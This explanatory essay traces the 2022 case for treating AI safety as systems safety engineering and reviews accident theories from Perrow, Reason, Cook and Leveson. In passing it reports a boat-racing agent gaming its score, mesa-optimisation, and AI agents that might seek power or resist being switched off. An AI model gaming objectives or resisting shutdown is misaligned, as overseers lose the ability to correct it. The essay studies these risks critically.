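# AI Safety as the Safety Engineering of Complex Systems: The Argument of 2022, Its Sources and Its Critics

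## What was proposed in 2022, by whom and to whom

In 2022 several researchers argued that the people who build artificial intelligence should handle its safety as engineers handle safety in aviation or nuclear power. On this view, developers should reduce many separate dangers, some in the software and others in the budgets, habits and incentives of the organisations around it, rather than wait for a single discovery that makes AI safe. They should also keep several layers of protection in case one fails. Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument with Thomas Woodside and Mantas Mazeika about catastrophes that AI might cause. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, made a related argument about harm that AI systems were already causing.

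### Terms

Most current AI is built with machine learning. Programmers choose a training procedure instead of writing out the rules the system follows. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the system gives good answers on example data. Nobody can read the weights as one reads a program, and tests give only limited assurance about cases they do not cover. *Alignment* is the problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals that people intend it to have. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika defined an *existential risk* as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential; human extinction is the clearest example. They acknowledged that people often consider such a risk from AI improbable, and cited some estimates below ten per cent for the next hundred years.

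Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe *safety engineering* as a collection of analyses and management practices for controlling dangerous situations. Engineers look for ways a system could hurt someone, trace the causes, add controls and keep monitoring the system once it is running. The discipline took shape around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that many of their losses came from avoidable design flaws and from human factors. *System safety* is the branch that treats safety as a property of the whole system and manages dangers throughout the system's life. Nancy Leveson is one of its pioneers, and Hendrycks and Dobbe both took much of what they brought to AI from her work.

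A *complex system*, such as a power grid, an ant colony or a financial market, consists of many interacting parts, and studying the parts separately does not explain what they do together. A *sociotechnical system* is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, operate and govern it. For an airliner, the system includes the pilots, the mechanics and the agency that certifies the aircraft. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) similarly defines an AI system as a technical artefact that automates or supports decisions, together with human agents and institutions.

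### The field the authors wanted to change

Hendrycks and Woodside began by observing that work on safety had not kept pace with the rest of machine learning. In 2012, training AlexNet, the image classifier that started the current period of machine learning, took only two graphics processors. Ten years later, the leading models needed thousands of processors and could write code, explain jokes and answer questions from the bar exam. The two reported that many machine-learning researchers rolled their eyes when someone raised the subject of safety, and that most of the top researchers had no sympathy for it.

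They were about as critical of the safety researchers. Much of the older work was mathematical and dealt with systems that nobody had yet built, and its researchers were still unsure which questions to pursue. Some established safety teams had begun to work on real networks, but often in ways that blurred the line between making them safer and making them more capable. In their judgement, neither group paid serious attention to incentives or organisations. In the *Conclusion* to the complex-systems chapter of his 2024 textbook, Hendrycks argued that people should stop thinking of AI safety as a mathematical puzzle with a final solution and treat it as a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort and strategies that change with circumstances.

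Hendrycks and Woodside were recruiting for an alternative, and they described the field a little too bleakly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, had already posed practical safety problems for machine learning in 2016, and in 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger had written at length about safety where several parties have a stake in a system. Hendrycks knew this work well and cited it in the paper from which his 2022 texts grew.

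### The forerunner of 2021

That paper was *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks published in September 2021 with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. They argued for urgency largely from the history of engineering. They cited a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, according to which engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. That figure concerns aircraft and may not apply well to a field that replaces its leading systems every year or so. Their second example, the internet, is closer to machine learning. Its designers gave no thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it.

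They also thought ordinary software engineering would be inadequate, because a neural network has no separate modules in which to locate an error and cannot be fixed with a short patch. They did not trust companies and regulators to fill the gap. In their account, Boeing made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors and also pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Regulators mostly write robust rules after a catastrophe, so the rules help prevent another one but come too late for the first.

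Hendrycks and colleagues divided the work into four areas:

- *Robustness*: systems that withstand rare events and deliberate attack. A self-driving car must recognise a stop sign, and must also ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
- *Monitoring*: tools that warn operators of anomalies, show when to trust a model's answer, and find functions that an attacker has hidden in it.
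- *Alignment*: objectives that capture what people want and that a system cannot game. In one boat-racing game an AI agent ran up a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats.
- *Systemic safety*: the surroundings of the AI system, for instance the security of the computers it runs on and the judgement of the officials who direct it.

A footnote illustrates the logic with the example of a wet floor. Systemic safety corresponds to a fan that dries the floor faster, monitoring to a warning sign that people heed, and robustness to the sturdiness of young people, who are hurt less by a fall. Alignment, which the authors describe as making the system itself less hazardous, has no counterpart in the example. Listing it as one of four areas implied that it was not enough on its own, since a system with well-chosen goals could still go wrong in an event nobody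 had prepared it for, or be taken over by an attacker. The authors therefore wanted work on all four areas, as successive layers of protection.

Still, this was a programme for technical researchers. The paper calls policy and governance integral to safe deployment but keeps to machine-learning experiments, because most of its expected readers were technical. Even its proposals for systemic safety are for more machine-learning tools, to detect cyberattacks or to help leaders forecast events in a crisis. It discusses organisations only briefly. The conclusion calls for a culture of safety, remarking that communities ask for "bridges" and never for "safe bridges". An appendix sketches a strategy of training people who can put safety measures into advanced systems, building a research community, establishing protocols, and forming partnerships among universities, industry and government.

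Hendrycks explained this restraint in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He wanted more than a third of the machine-learning research community to work on safety problems, and he wanted the wider field to treat AI at least as seriously as nuclear power plants. That would take thousands of researchers, far more than the few people already motivated by existential risk. He doubted that philosophical arguments would win them over and hoped that interesting problems and professional prestige would. He also warned the alignment community against sneering at people who worked on near-term problems. For the same reason, he and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly, a system that matches humans at most intellectual tasks). They kept existential risk implicit or wrote "permanent catastrophe". The appendix scores the importance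 of twelve research problems partly by their bearing on permanent catastrophes, so an attentive reader could infer the concern.

### The texts on catastrophic risk

In the spring of 2022 Hendrycks turned to readers who already took existential risk seriously. He and Woodside published *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a sequence of posts on the internet forums where much of the discussion of that risk takes place. GreaterWrong, a mirror of one of these forums, dates the first two posts to 9 May. A post on complex systems and one on choosing research problems followed within about a month. On 10 June *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) revisited many of the areas of the 2021 paper and gave the existential-risk reasons for each. Hendrycks and Woodside explained that the earlier paper had held these reasons back because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive.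 They had announced a sixth post, on how to do good research, but the sequence lists only five.

Hendrycks and Woodside based their approach on what they called three pillars. One is the method of machine-learning research, in which researchers break a distant goal into small empirical problems, measure progress on each, and let anonymous reviewers judge the results. They granted that the system of conferences and citations is broken in some ways, but held that the machine-learning community had the best record of solving technical problems in AI, and that safety involves many such problems.

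Another pillar is to keep *capabilities externalities* small, which means that safety research should not make models more able in general as a side effect. Safety and general ability are hard to separate, because a system with a better model of the world is less likely to cause unintended damage but will also be better at most other things. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore asked empirical researchers to show by measurement that a safety method had not also raised general ability.

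The remaining pillar is the sociotechnical view that preventing a catastrophe takes more than technical work. AI safety therefore also includes incentives, protocols and *safety culture*, meaning the attitudes and habits of an organisation or research field concerning safety.

Only one of the pillars, the sociotechnical view, comes from accident research, and each can be accepted without the others. Someone could believe that benchmarks and peer review are the way to make AI safer without having any interest in Leveson's work. Her work also gives no obvious reason to worry about capabilities externalities, since an aircraft engineer who tries to build a safer engine and ends up with a more powerful one has usually harmed nobody. The worry about externalities comes from a belief about AI in particular, that more general ability brings more danger.

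*Pragmatic AI Safety* presents its approach as one that would "stand alongside current approaches, rather than replace them." This is easy to accept for the research method and the sociotechnical view, which add people and topics. It is harder to accept for the rule on capabilities, because anyone who adopted it would have to give up some of the work that established safety teams were then doing.

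*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Hendrycks and Mazeika, followed on 13 June 2022 and was revised until September. It is a guide for researchers, and by far the most explicit of these texts about its debt to safety engineering. Hendrycks and Mazeika complained that the literature on existential risk relied on "inchoate hazard analysis" and offered the vocabulary of other industries as a remedy. They kept the four areas of 2021 but widened the surrounding context, adding to cybersecurity and forecasting the size of a safety team and its share of computing power, competitive pressure, and the prudence of an organisation's leaders. They also designed a form, the X-Risk Sheet, on which researchers would state how their paper bears on existential risk. The title includes an abbreviation of "existential risk", a phrase Hendrycks had kept out of sight nine months earlier.

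### Future catastrophe and present harm

Dobbe had finished his chapter for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance* before any of this. It is dated January 2022 and became public in February. He wrote for policy makers, system designers and managers, and he wanted people put at risk by AI systems to have a voice in the safeguards. He applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, drawing on documented harms such as the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal.

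In October 2022, Rismani and colleagues from Google, McGill University, the Australian National University and the US Naval Postgraduate School joined this side of the discussion. They wrote of "social and ethical risks", such as a system allocating resources unfairly or entrenching inequality. Between June and August, they had interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about how they managed such risks and about two hazard analysis methods from safety engineering, one of them Leveson's.

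Dobbe's paper and Hendrycks and Mazeika's both draw on Leveson in calling safety an *emergent property* of the whole system. On this view, safety arises from the interaction of technology, people and institutions, and no component has it by itself. Both papers conclude that a better model alone cannot make an AI system safe. A laboratory worried about losing control of a future system would therefore have some of the same work to do as a ministry worried about false accusations of fraud.

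But the two streams differed greatly in how they treated existing AI safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues presented their 2021 list as a revised and expanded successor to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Dobbe cites the same paper as an example of what had gone wrong, objecting that it concentrates on the model and its objective function and does not deal fully with how people use the system in practice.

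Hendrycks and Mazeika define *hazard* more broadly than Dobbe does. They count any source of danger with the potential to harm, so bad management is a hazard in its own right. Dobbe keeps Leveson's definition, a state of the system that will lead to an accident under worst-case outside conditions. Under that definition, two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard, and bad management is one of its causes. The narrow definition gives a designer something definite to rule out, while the broad one includes influences such as competition between companies, which no designer can exclude by a requirement.

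They also disagree about reliability, and Leveson's view clearly supports Dobbe's. Her first lesson, as Dobbe gives it, is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Hendrycks had written in his comment for the Alignment Newsletter that it is hard to be safe without high reliability.

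## How safety engineers came to explain accidents by systems instead of root causes

In the oldest of the accident theories behind the 2022 texts, an accident is a chain of events that starts with a *root cause* and ends with an injury. H. W. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, drew the chain in the 1930s as five falling dominoes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* lists them as the person's social environment and ancestry, a personal fault such as forgetfulness, the unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Removing one domino keeps the later ones from falling. Investigators who think this way work back from the injury until they reach a link they can remove, and since most of Heinrich's dominoes concern a person, that link is often a worker.

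Dobbe, relaying the second of Leveson's lessons, objects that people who look for a chain of events tend to isolate a technical fault or an operator's mistake and overlook the conditions that made it likely. Some of those conditions are not events. Suppose a company cuts its maintenance because it has had no accident for years, and the cut makes an accident more likely. An investigator who lists the events of the final hour will find neither the good record nor the cut. Hendrycks and Mazeika include such feedback loops among the things that a search for root causes misses. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, make a similar complaint about most accident analysis techniques and propose modelling how an organisation's behaviour changes over time.

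### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

The accident that did most to weaken confidence in the chain model began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the sequence. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it as steam, while the control room instruments showed the valve as closed.

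No instrument measured how much water covered the reactor core. The operators judged it from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. That level was high, and they were afraid of filling the tank completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted. The two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

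Two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, told the press that one valve had failed and that the operators had then not followed the correct procedure. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow rejected this explanation in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). Valves of the same kind had stuck at least eleven times at other plants. After an earlier failure at Three Mile Island, the plant had installed an indicator, but it chose a cheap version that showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had responded. During the accident, so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off. Some of Babcock & Wilcox's own experts also shared the operators' fear of a full pressuriser.

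Perrow called this a *normal accident*, meaning that it is inherent in the system, even if it is rare. Designs, machines and operators all fail occasionally, so people install safeguards. But sooner or later a few small failures will combine in a way that no designer foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counted four such failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

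A system needs two properties to be prone to such accidents. One is *interactive complexity*, which means parts affect one another in ways that people did not plan and cannot easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property, but an assembly line does not, because a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. The other is *tight coupling*, which means there is little slack. Steps must follow in a fixed order and without delay, and nobody can improvise a substitute, so a failure spreads before people can stop it. Perrow sorted whole industries by these properties.

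| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant, chemical plant, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line, trade school | University |

A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is simpler but tightly coupled, so engineers can understand why it is failing and still be unable to stop the flood. Perrow thought that managers of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need central command, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But they also need local judgement, because only the people at the controls can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He found no good way to have both. If such a system could also kill hundreds of people in a single accident, he advised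 abandoning it, scaling it back sharply, or redesigning it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

His claim that nobody could have prevented Three Mile Island is weaker than the rest of his account, because his own research describes earlier warning signs. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at about nine per cent of its capacity and suffered no damage. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated and wrote a memo suggesting that all similar plants be warned, but it was still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately described almost the whole sequence of events in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977.

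Perrow replied that American utilities were filing some 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and that people could tell which one mattered only in hindsight. This is a fair defence of the manager who did not act on the memo, but it does not make the accident unimaginable, since two engineers had imagined it. Later events gave Perrow better support. The company's new instructions proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the experts revised them back towards the old ones.

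Perrow's theory also covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. In *Accidents, Normal*, he conceded that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez were not normal accidents in his sense, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. The NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. This record does not refute him, and it is hard to say what record would have, because "near accidents" is a vague phrase and he held that a catastrophe also needs bad luck, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighbourhood.

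### Failures that lie in wait

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, accepted that several failures must combine to cause an accident and asked how long each had existed beforehand. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates *active failures*, the mistakes of pilots or control-room staff that have an immediate effect, from *latent failures*, decisions by designers, managers or regulators that do no visible harm for years. Reason compared latent failures to germs that live in a healthy body and cause illness only when something else weakens it.

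In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. The open doors were an active failure by an overworked and undermanned crew. The undermanning, management's pressure to keep to a tight schedule and the unsuitable docking facilities were already in place when the ship sailed. Reason thought managers would tend to settle conflicts between production and safety in favour of production, because money spent on production brings quick and clear results, while the best result of money spent on safety is that no accident happens.

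Reason took his evidence from the American nuclear industry's own institute, which had examined 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984 and assigned them 387 root causes, about two per event. Problems of human performance made up 52% of the causes, but Reason attributed only about 8% of all causes to the operators. Counting only failures to follow procedures gives roughly the same figure, so he seems to have blamed every gap in training and every miscommunication on the organisation. A stricter count could put the operators' share higher. Even so, the largest group of human performance problems, at 43%, was deficient procedures and documents, which cannot be blamed on the person on shift.

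Reason drew a productive organisation as five planes, one behind another: senior decision makers, line managers, working conditions, the work itself, and the defences. A bad decision at the top changes form as it passes through the planes. For instance, a cut in the training budget may become ignorance in one worker and overload in another. An accident needs a path through all the defences at once, which he called a "trajectory of opportunity".

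*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* dates the better-known picture of his idea to 2000. In this picture, each barrier against harm is a slice of cheese and each weakness is a hole. The holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they line up. Engineers call such layering *defence in depth*, and how much safety the layers add depends on whether their weaknesses are related.

Reason may not have left the chain of events behind. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups his Swiss cheese model with Heinrich's domino model as chain-of-event models, and *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* classes it as "complex linear". The drawing of the model shows a hazard moving in a straight line, but Reason's 1990 text is less linear. In the text, one poor decision by senior managers can weaken several layers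 of defence together, which the drawing obscures by showing the holes in the layers as random.

Reason wrote that his comparison of latent failures to germs was far from a workable theory, and that it would fail if investigators could find these failures only after an accident. A workable theory would need indicators that investigators could measure beforehand and link to accident rates across many kinds of system. He cited one encouraging study, in which top management's concern for safety and the quality of the safety information system best distinguished safe companies from unsafe ones.

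Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, condensed much of this thinking into eighteen short points in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He observed that dangerous systems such as hospitals and power stations already have many defences that mostly work. The systems also contain many small flaws at any moment, because removing all of them would cost too much and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. Each flaw is harmless alone, and a catastrophe needs several together, so Cook considered it a mistake to search for a single root cause. He attributed that search to a social need to blame somebody or something specific.

 

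Cook's most original points concern the people who run such systems. They constantly make small adjustments, each a gamble, to keep production going and prevent accidents at the same time. After an accident, outsiders who know the outcome call the failed gamble an error and forget the ones that succeeded. Cook also warned that remedies introduced after an accident usually add parts and connections, which make later failures harder to detect.

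He offered almost no data, and he went too far in claiming that blocking the last accident's path achieves little. He reasoned that the mixture of flaws keeps changing, so an identical accident is already very unlikely. Yet Three Mile Island came close to repeating Davis-Besse. Perrow also mentions the DC-10 airliner, whose cargo doors blew open three times despite repeated warnings; the third time, everyone on board a full aircraft died. A fix for the last accident sometimes prevents the next one, even where no single cause explains either.

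### Accidents as a loss of control

Reason and Cook still explained accidents by combinations of failures, but Leveson argued that an accident can happen without any part failing. Her standard example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) explains that the lander's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, but other engineers had written the software, as instructed, to treat a signal from the legs as touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, the software and the engines all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how these parts would interact.

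Leveson's accident model, *STAMP* (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst begins with the *safety constraints*, the conditions that must always hold, such as that aircraft keep a minimum distance apart or that the current is off whenever the door to the high-voltage equipment is open. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an institution, enforces a constraint through *control actions* that affect a process. The controller uses *feedback* about the process to update its *process model*, a representation of the process's current state. A human controller's process model is what the person believes is going on. An accident happens when the controls do not enforce a constraint.

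Dobbe sets out four conditions that control requires, and Three Mile Island illustrates each of them:

- *Goal*: the controller has objectives and safety constraints to enforce. The operators had to keep the core under water.
- *Action*: the controller can affect the process. The operators could do so with the emergency pumps.
- *Observability*: the controller can find out the state of the process. The operators had no gauge for the water over the core and a misleading indicator for the valve.
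- *Model*: the controller has a model of the process. The operators believed that a full pressuriser meant a covered core, which was true on an ordinary day.

Control can go wrong in four ways. A controller may take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long. The operators in Pennsylvania took an unsafe action when they cut back the water, and omitted a necessary one when they left the leak open for more than two hours. Both mistakes followed from what they believed about the reactor. The operators at Davis-Besse had also cut back the water, which suggests that a water gauge might have helped far more than a sterner warning to be careful. STPA, the hazard-analysis procedure based on STAMP, uses the four kinds of unsafe control to look for such problems before an accident.

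The general diagram of a regulated industry arranges controllers in levels, with a legislature at the top, then regulators, company managers, project managers and operators, and the physical process at the bottom. Controllers at each level constrain the level below through laws, standards, budgets or instructions, and need reports from it to know whether the constraints are holding. The structure has one branch for developing the product and another for operating it, and the two must communicate. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell the airlines what quality of maintenance its safety analysis assumed.

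The same faults can occur at any level. A health minister who receives no reports of contaminated water will believe that a town's water is safe and act on that belief, much as the reactor operators acted on theirs. Two officials may each assume that the other is dealing with a problem. The structure also decays as budgets shrink and checks lapse, until a small disturbance is enough to cause an accident. Leveson and colleagues argue that the particular trigger then hardly matters, because another would have come along.

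Leveson and colleagues applied STAMP to the Space Shuttle organisation after the loss of Columbia, to missile defence and to outpatient surgery. In a simulation of NASA's plan to return to the Moon, pressure to finish sooner caused so much rework that it shortened the schedule by less than 2%, and it made the design much less safe. Managers found the result surprising and persuasive. But a simulation's results follow from its assumptions, and Leveson and colleagues give no figures on whether organisations that use STAMP go on to have fewer accidents. They argue for it mainly because it describes accidents, such as the loss of Mars Polar Lander, that the older models can't account for.

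### Whether accidents are inevitable

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others had by then responded to Perrow's pessimism by looking for organisations that ran dangerous technology with hardly any serious accidents, which they named *high-reliability organisations*. According to Reason, La Porte's group at Berkeley studied American air traffic control, a Californian utility's electricity system and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. The researchers credited these organisations' safety records to habits such as a preoccupation with small failures, and concluded that an organisation with the right behaviour and attitudes can avoid the accidents Perrow thought normal.

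In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow replied by citing Scott Sagan, who had used both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory to examine accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and found the high-reliability view inadequate. Leveson and colleagues doubt that such cases can show which theory is right. A long list of near misses with nuclear weapons may be evidence of luck or of effective defences.

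They think both schools are wrong. They point out that Perrow's chart predicts accidents badly. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in its most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners very seldom crash. Mining, which he placed low on the chart, has always killed many people. Perrow himself admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how many accidents it had, which would make the argument circular. Their deeper objection is that engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled each design is, so these are not fixed properties of an industry. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

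That example also counts against the high-reliability researchers, who had presented air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that good habits kept safe. Leveson and colleagues add that the researchers chose organisations because they were successful, then assumed that the habits they saw there had caused the success. La Porte himself described these organisations as knowing nearly everything technical about their work and using processes that had hardly changed for years. Safety was also nearly their whole purpose. An aircraft carrier in peacetime loses little by cancelling flights in bad weather, but a chemical company cannot halt production so easily.

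The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, which the high-reliability school took as proof that the people on the spot should make decisions. Leveson and colleagues reply that this works because aborting a landing over an empty sea is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have nearly hit aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot cannot see enough of the system to avoid this, so someone has to change the runways or the procedures.

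They accuse both schools of confusing safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but the specification can be wrong. Engineers had calculated an average of 10,000 years between failures for reactors of the Chernobyl design.

Perrow and Leveson disagree less about whether accidents are inevitable than their quarrel suggests. Perrow wrote that most systems become simpler or more loosely coupled over time, citing air traffic control, and allowed that nuclear plants might too. Normal accidents are rare in his theory, so a low accident rate does not contradict it. Leveson and colleagues accept that complex systems tend to have more accidents and that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. The remaining dispute is over whether the people who pay for a dangerous system will accept a slower and safer version. Perrow doubted they would,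 noting that Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient, and that American utilities had enlarged a naval design to an unsafe size to save money.

### What the 2022 authors took from each school

Dobbe's chapter relies on Leveson's theory throughout, so it too has little evidence on outcomes. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on every side. They take from Perrow the advice to loosen the coupling between components so that failures cascade less quickly, from Leveson the diagram of a control structure, and from Cook the practice of asking how various factors contributed to a failure instead of which one was to blame. Their confidence is closest to that of the high-reliability school, since they write that the concepts of system safety have allowed dozens of industries to run high-risk systems "without catastrophes".

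Perrow would have disagreed, because he considered three remedies for the most dangerous systems: redesigning them, scaling them back, or leaving them unbuilt. Hendrycks and Mazeika kept only redesign, and their list of safe design principles omits the other two. Leveson and colleagues would have asked whether the industries with good safety records resembled machine learning, which lacks both the nearly complete technical knowledge and the stable processes of high-reliability organisations.

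The clearest conflict concerns *redundancy*, the use of duplicate parts so that no single failure is fatal. Hendrycks and Mazeika list it beside loose coupling as a principle of safe design. Perrow believed that redundancy makes systems harder to understand and tempts people into taking risks. Leveson and colleagues agree and cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose joints had two rubber seals. The failure of one seal led to the failure of the other, and having a spare had helped persuade managers that a cold-weather launch would be safe. Leveson and colleagues count redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive safety measures, and would rather remove the hazard or simplify the design.

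None of this matters much for Hendrycks and Mazeika's purpose, which was to get researchers credit for work that reduces risk indirectly. A list of things that have contributed to accidents can serve that purpose without a single theory behind it. The inconsistency matters when a developer has to choose. Suppose a laboratory has the resources for either a second system to monitor its model or a year of work making the model simpler and giving it less to control, but not both. The list supports both options, but the second is higher in Leveson's ranking.

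## The claim that neural networks, laboratories and the research field are complex systems

Accident researchers had studied power stations, ferries and spacecraft, so Hendrycks and Woodside needed a reason to expect the same lessons to hold for AI, which they gave in the third post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*. AI differs in important ways from a rocket, a power plant or a computer program. To avoid relying too heavily on one example, they asked what had made complex systems in general safer. They classed the trained network, the organisation that runs it and the research community as complex systems. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, repeated the claim for AI systems and the societies in which they operate.

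The class of complex systems is so large that belonging to it proves little by itself. An ant colony and a power grid are both complex systems, but almost nothing an entomologist knows will help an electrical engineer. A lesson from one complex system holds for another only if it follows from a feature they share, so applying it to neural networks, laboratories and the research field requires separate evidence for each.

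### Four hallmarks of a network

Hendrycks and Woodside list four hallmarks of complex systems in neural networks. One is that functions are *highly distributed*. A concept such as "dog" is usually spread across many units, each carrying a fragment of it, often with duplicates. Jacob Steinhardt, in whose research group Hendrycks was a doctoral student, took up the whole argument in *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023). He cites work showing that networks often learn several copies of one function, so an engineer who disables one copy to find out what it does may notice no change.

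Networks also have *numerous weak nonlinear connections*. Most of their weights are not zero, and they apply a nonlinear function between layers, without which the layers would reduce to a single linear equation. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are far more hopeful than Hendrycks and Woodside about explaining networks, but they too describe the learning process as nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional. Networks do have this hallmark, but it excludes very little. Even a light switch is nonlinear, and a weight can differ from zero without noticeably affecting any answer.

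*Self-organisation* is more doubtful. Programmers specify only a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, and training determines the network's internal content. But in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science, distinguish two ways order can arise. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as a crystal or a gas, it comes from large numbers of simple parts following simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the system extracts it from a rich environment. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure although nobody selected or trained it to. A language model produces grammatical sentences because its developers trained it to predict enormous numbers of them, which Krakauer and colleagues would rather call learning. If they are right,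 developers have some power over what forms inside a network, because they choose the data.

The last hallmark is *adaptivity*. Hendrycks and Woodside point to few-shot models, which pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and online models, which go on learning while in use. But developers commonly fix a model's weights before release, so what it picks up from a prompt is lost when the prompt is gone, whereas a firm that changes its habits after a fine keeps the new ones. Steinhardt admits that neurons, unlike the people in a firm, are not adaptive agents. He suggests that groups of neurons might still acquire something like agency, much as a compulsion in the human brain can generate excuses for continuing it, but he gives no example of this in an artificial network. His stronger point is that users, other programs and the internet surround a deployed model and adapt to it,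 although the adaptive system is then the model together with its users.

### The laws of John Gall

The post's more specific claims come mostly from *The Systems Bible* by John Gall, an American paediatrician who in the 1970s began collecting sardonic laws about why systems don't work as their creators hoped. Hendrycks and Woodside hold that several ideas in AI safety are instances of these laws, and that complex-systems theory therefore predicts as well as explains. Gall argued largely from anecdotes, so his laws are only as trustworthy as they have proved accurate.

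According to one of them, systems develop goals of their own the instant they come into being. Hendrycks and Woodside apply this to AI systems that might seek power or try to preserve themselves. AI researchers had worried about that for years, but for a different reason. A government department resists closure partly because its staff want to keep their jobs, whereas an AI agent might resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task. Evidence about how departments behave therefore doesn't show how AI agents would behave, and applying the principle to AI restates a known concern.

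The word "goal" is also too broad here. Steinhardt mentions that for parts of the COVID-19 pandemic society seemed to have the "goal" of keeping the reproduction number (how many people each patient infects) close to 1, because people became less cautious when case counts fell and more cautious when they rose. Nobody was aiming for that number. A feedback loop that settles at some value has a goal in a much weaker sense than an agent that makes plans to stay there.

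Another law is that "intrasystem goals come first". A department given one part of an organisation's purpose may end up serving that part, or itself, at the expense of the whole. Hendrycks and Woodside compare this to *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a network that pursues a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. They write that systems theory had predicted this on a more general level for decades. That is generous to Gall, since they drew the comparison after AI researchers had described the problem. The mechanisms also differ, because a manager divides a goal among departments, while training keeps the goal whole and reinforces whatever internal arrangement scores well. The comparison is an analogy, and it gives somebody who finds mesa-optimisation implausible no new reason to believe in it.

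Gall also held that a complex system that works has invariably evolved from a simple system that worked. Hendrycks and Woodside take this as advice to make today's simpler AI systems safe and scale them up carefully, instead of designing a safe and very advanced one from scratch. This is another analogy, and a loose one, because developers usually train each large model from random weights and reuse only the recipe from the smaller one. The advice may still be sound, since a team that cannot align a small model is unlikely to align a big one.

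The post adds the engineer Tom Gilb's law that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that fast-moving AI may need oversight from other AI systems. Those overseers would also be complex systems, so every law on the list would apply to them.

### Whether a larger model behaves like a smaller one

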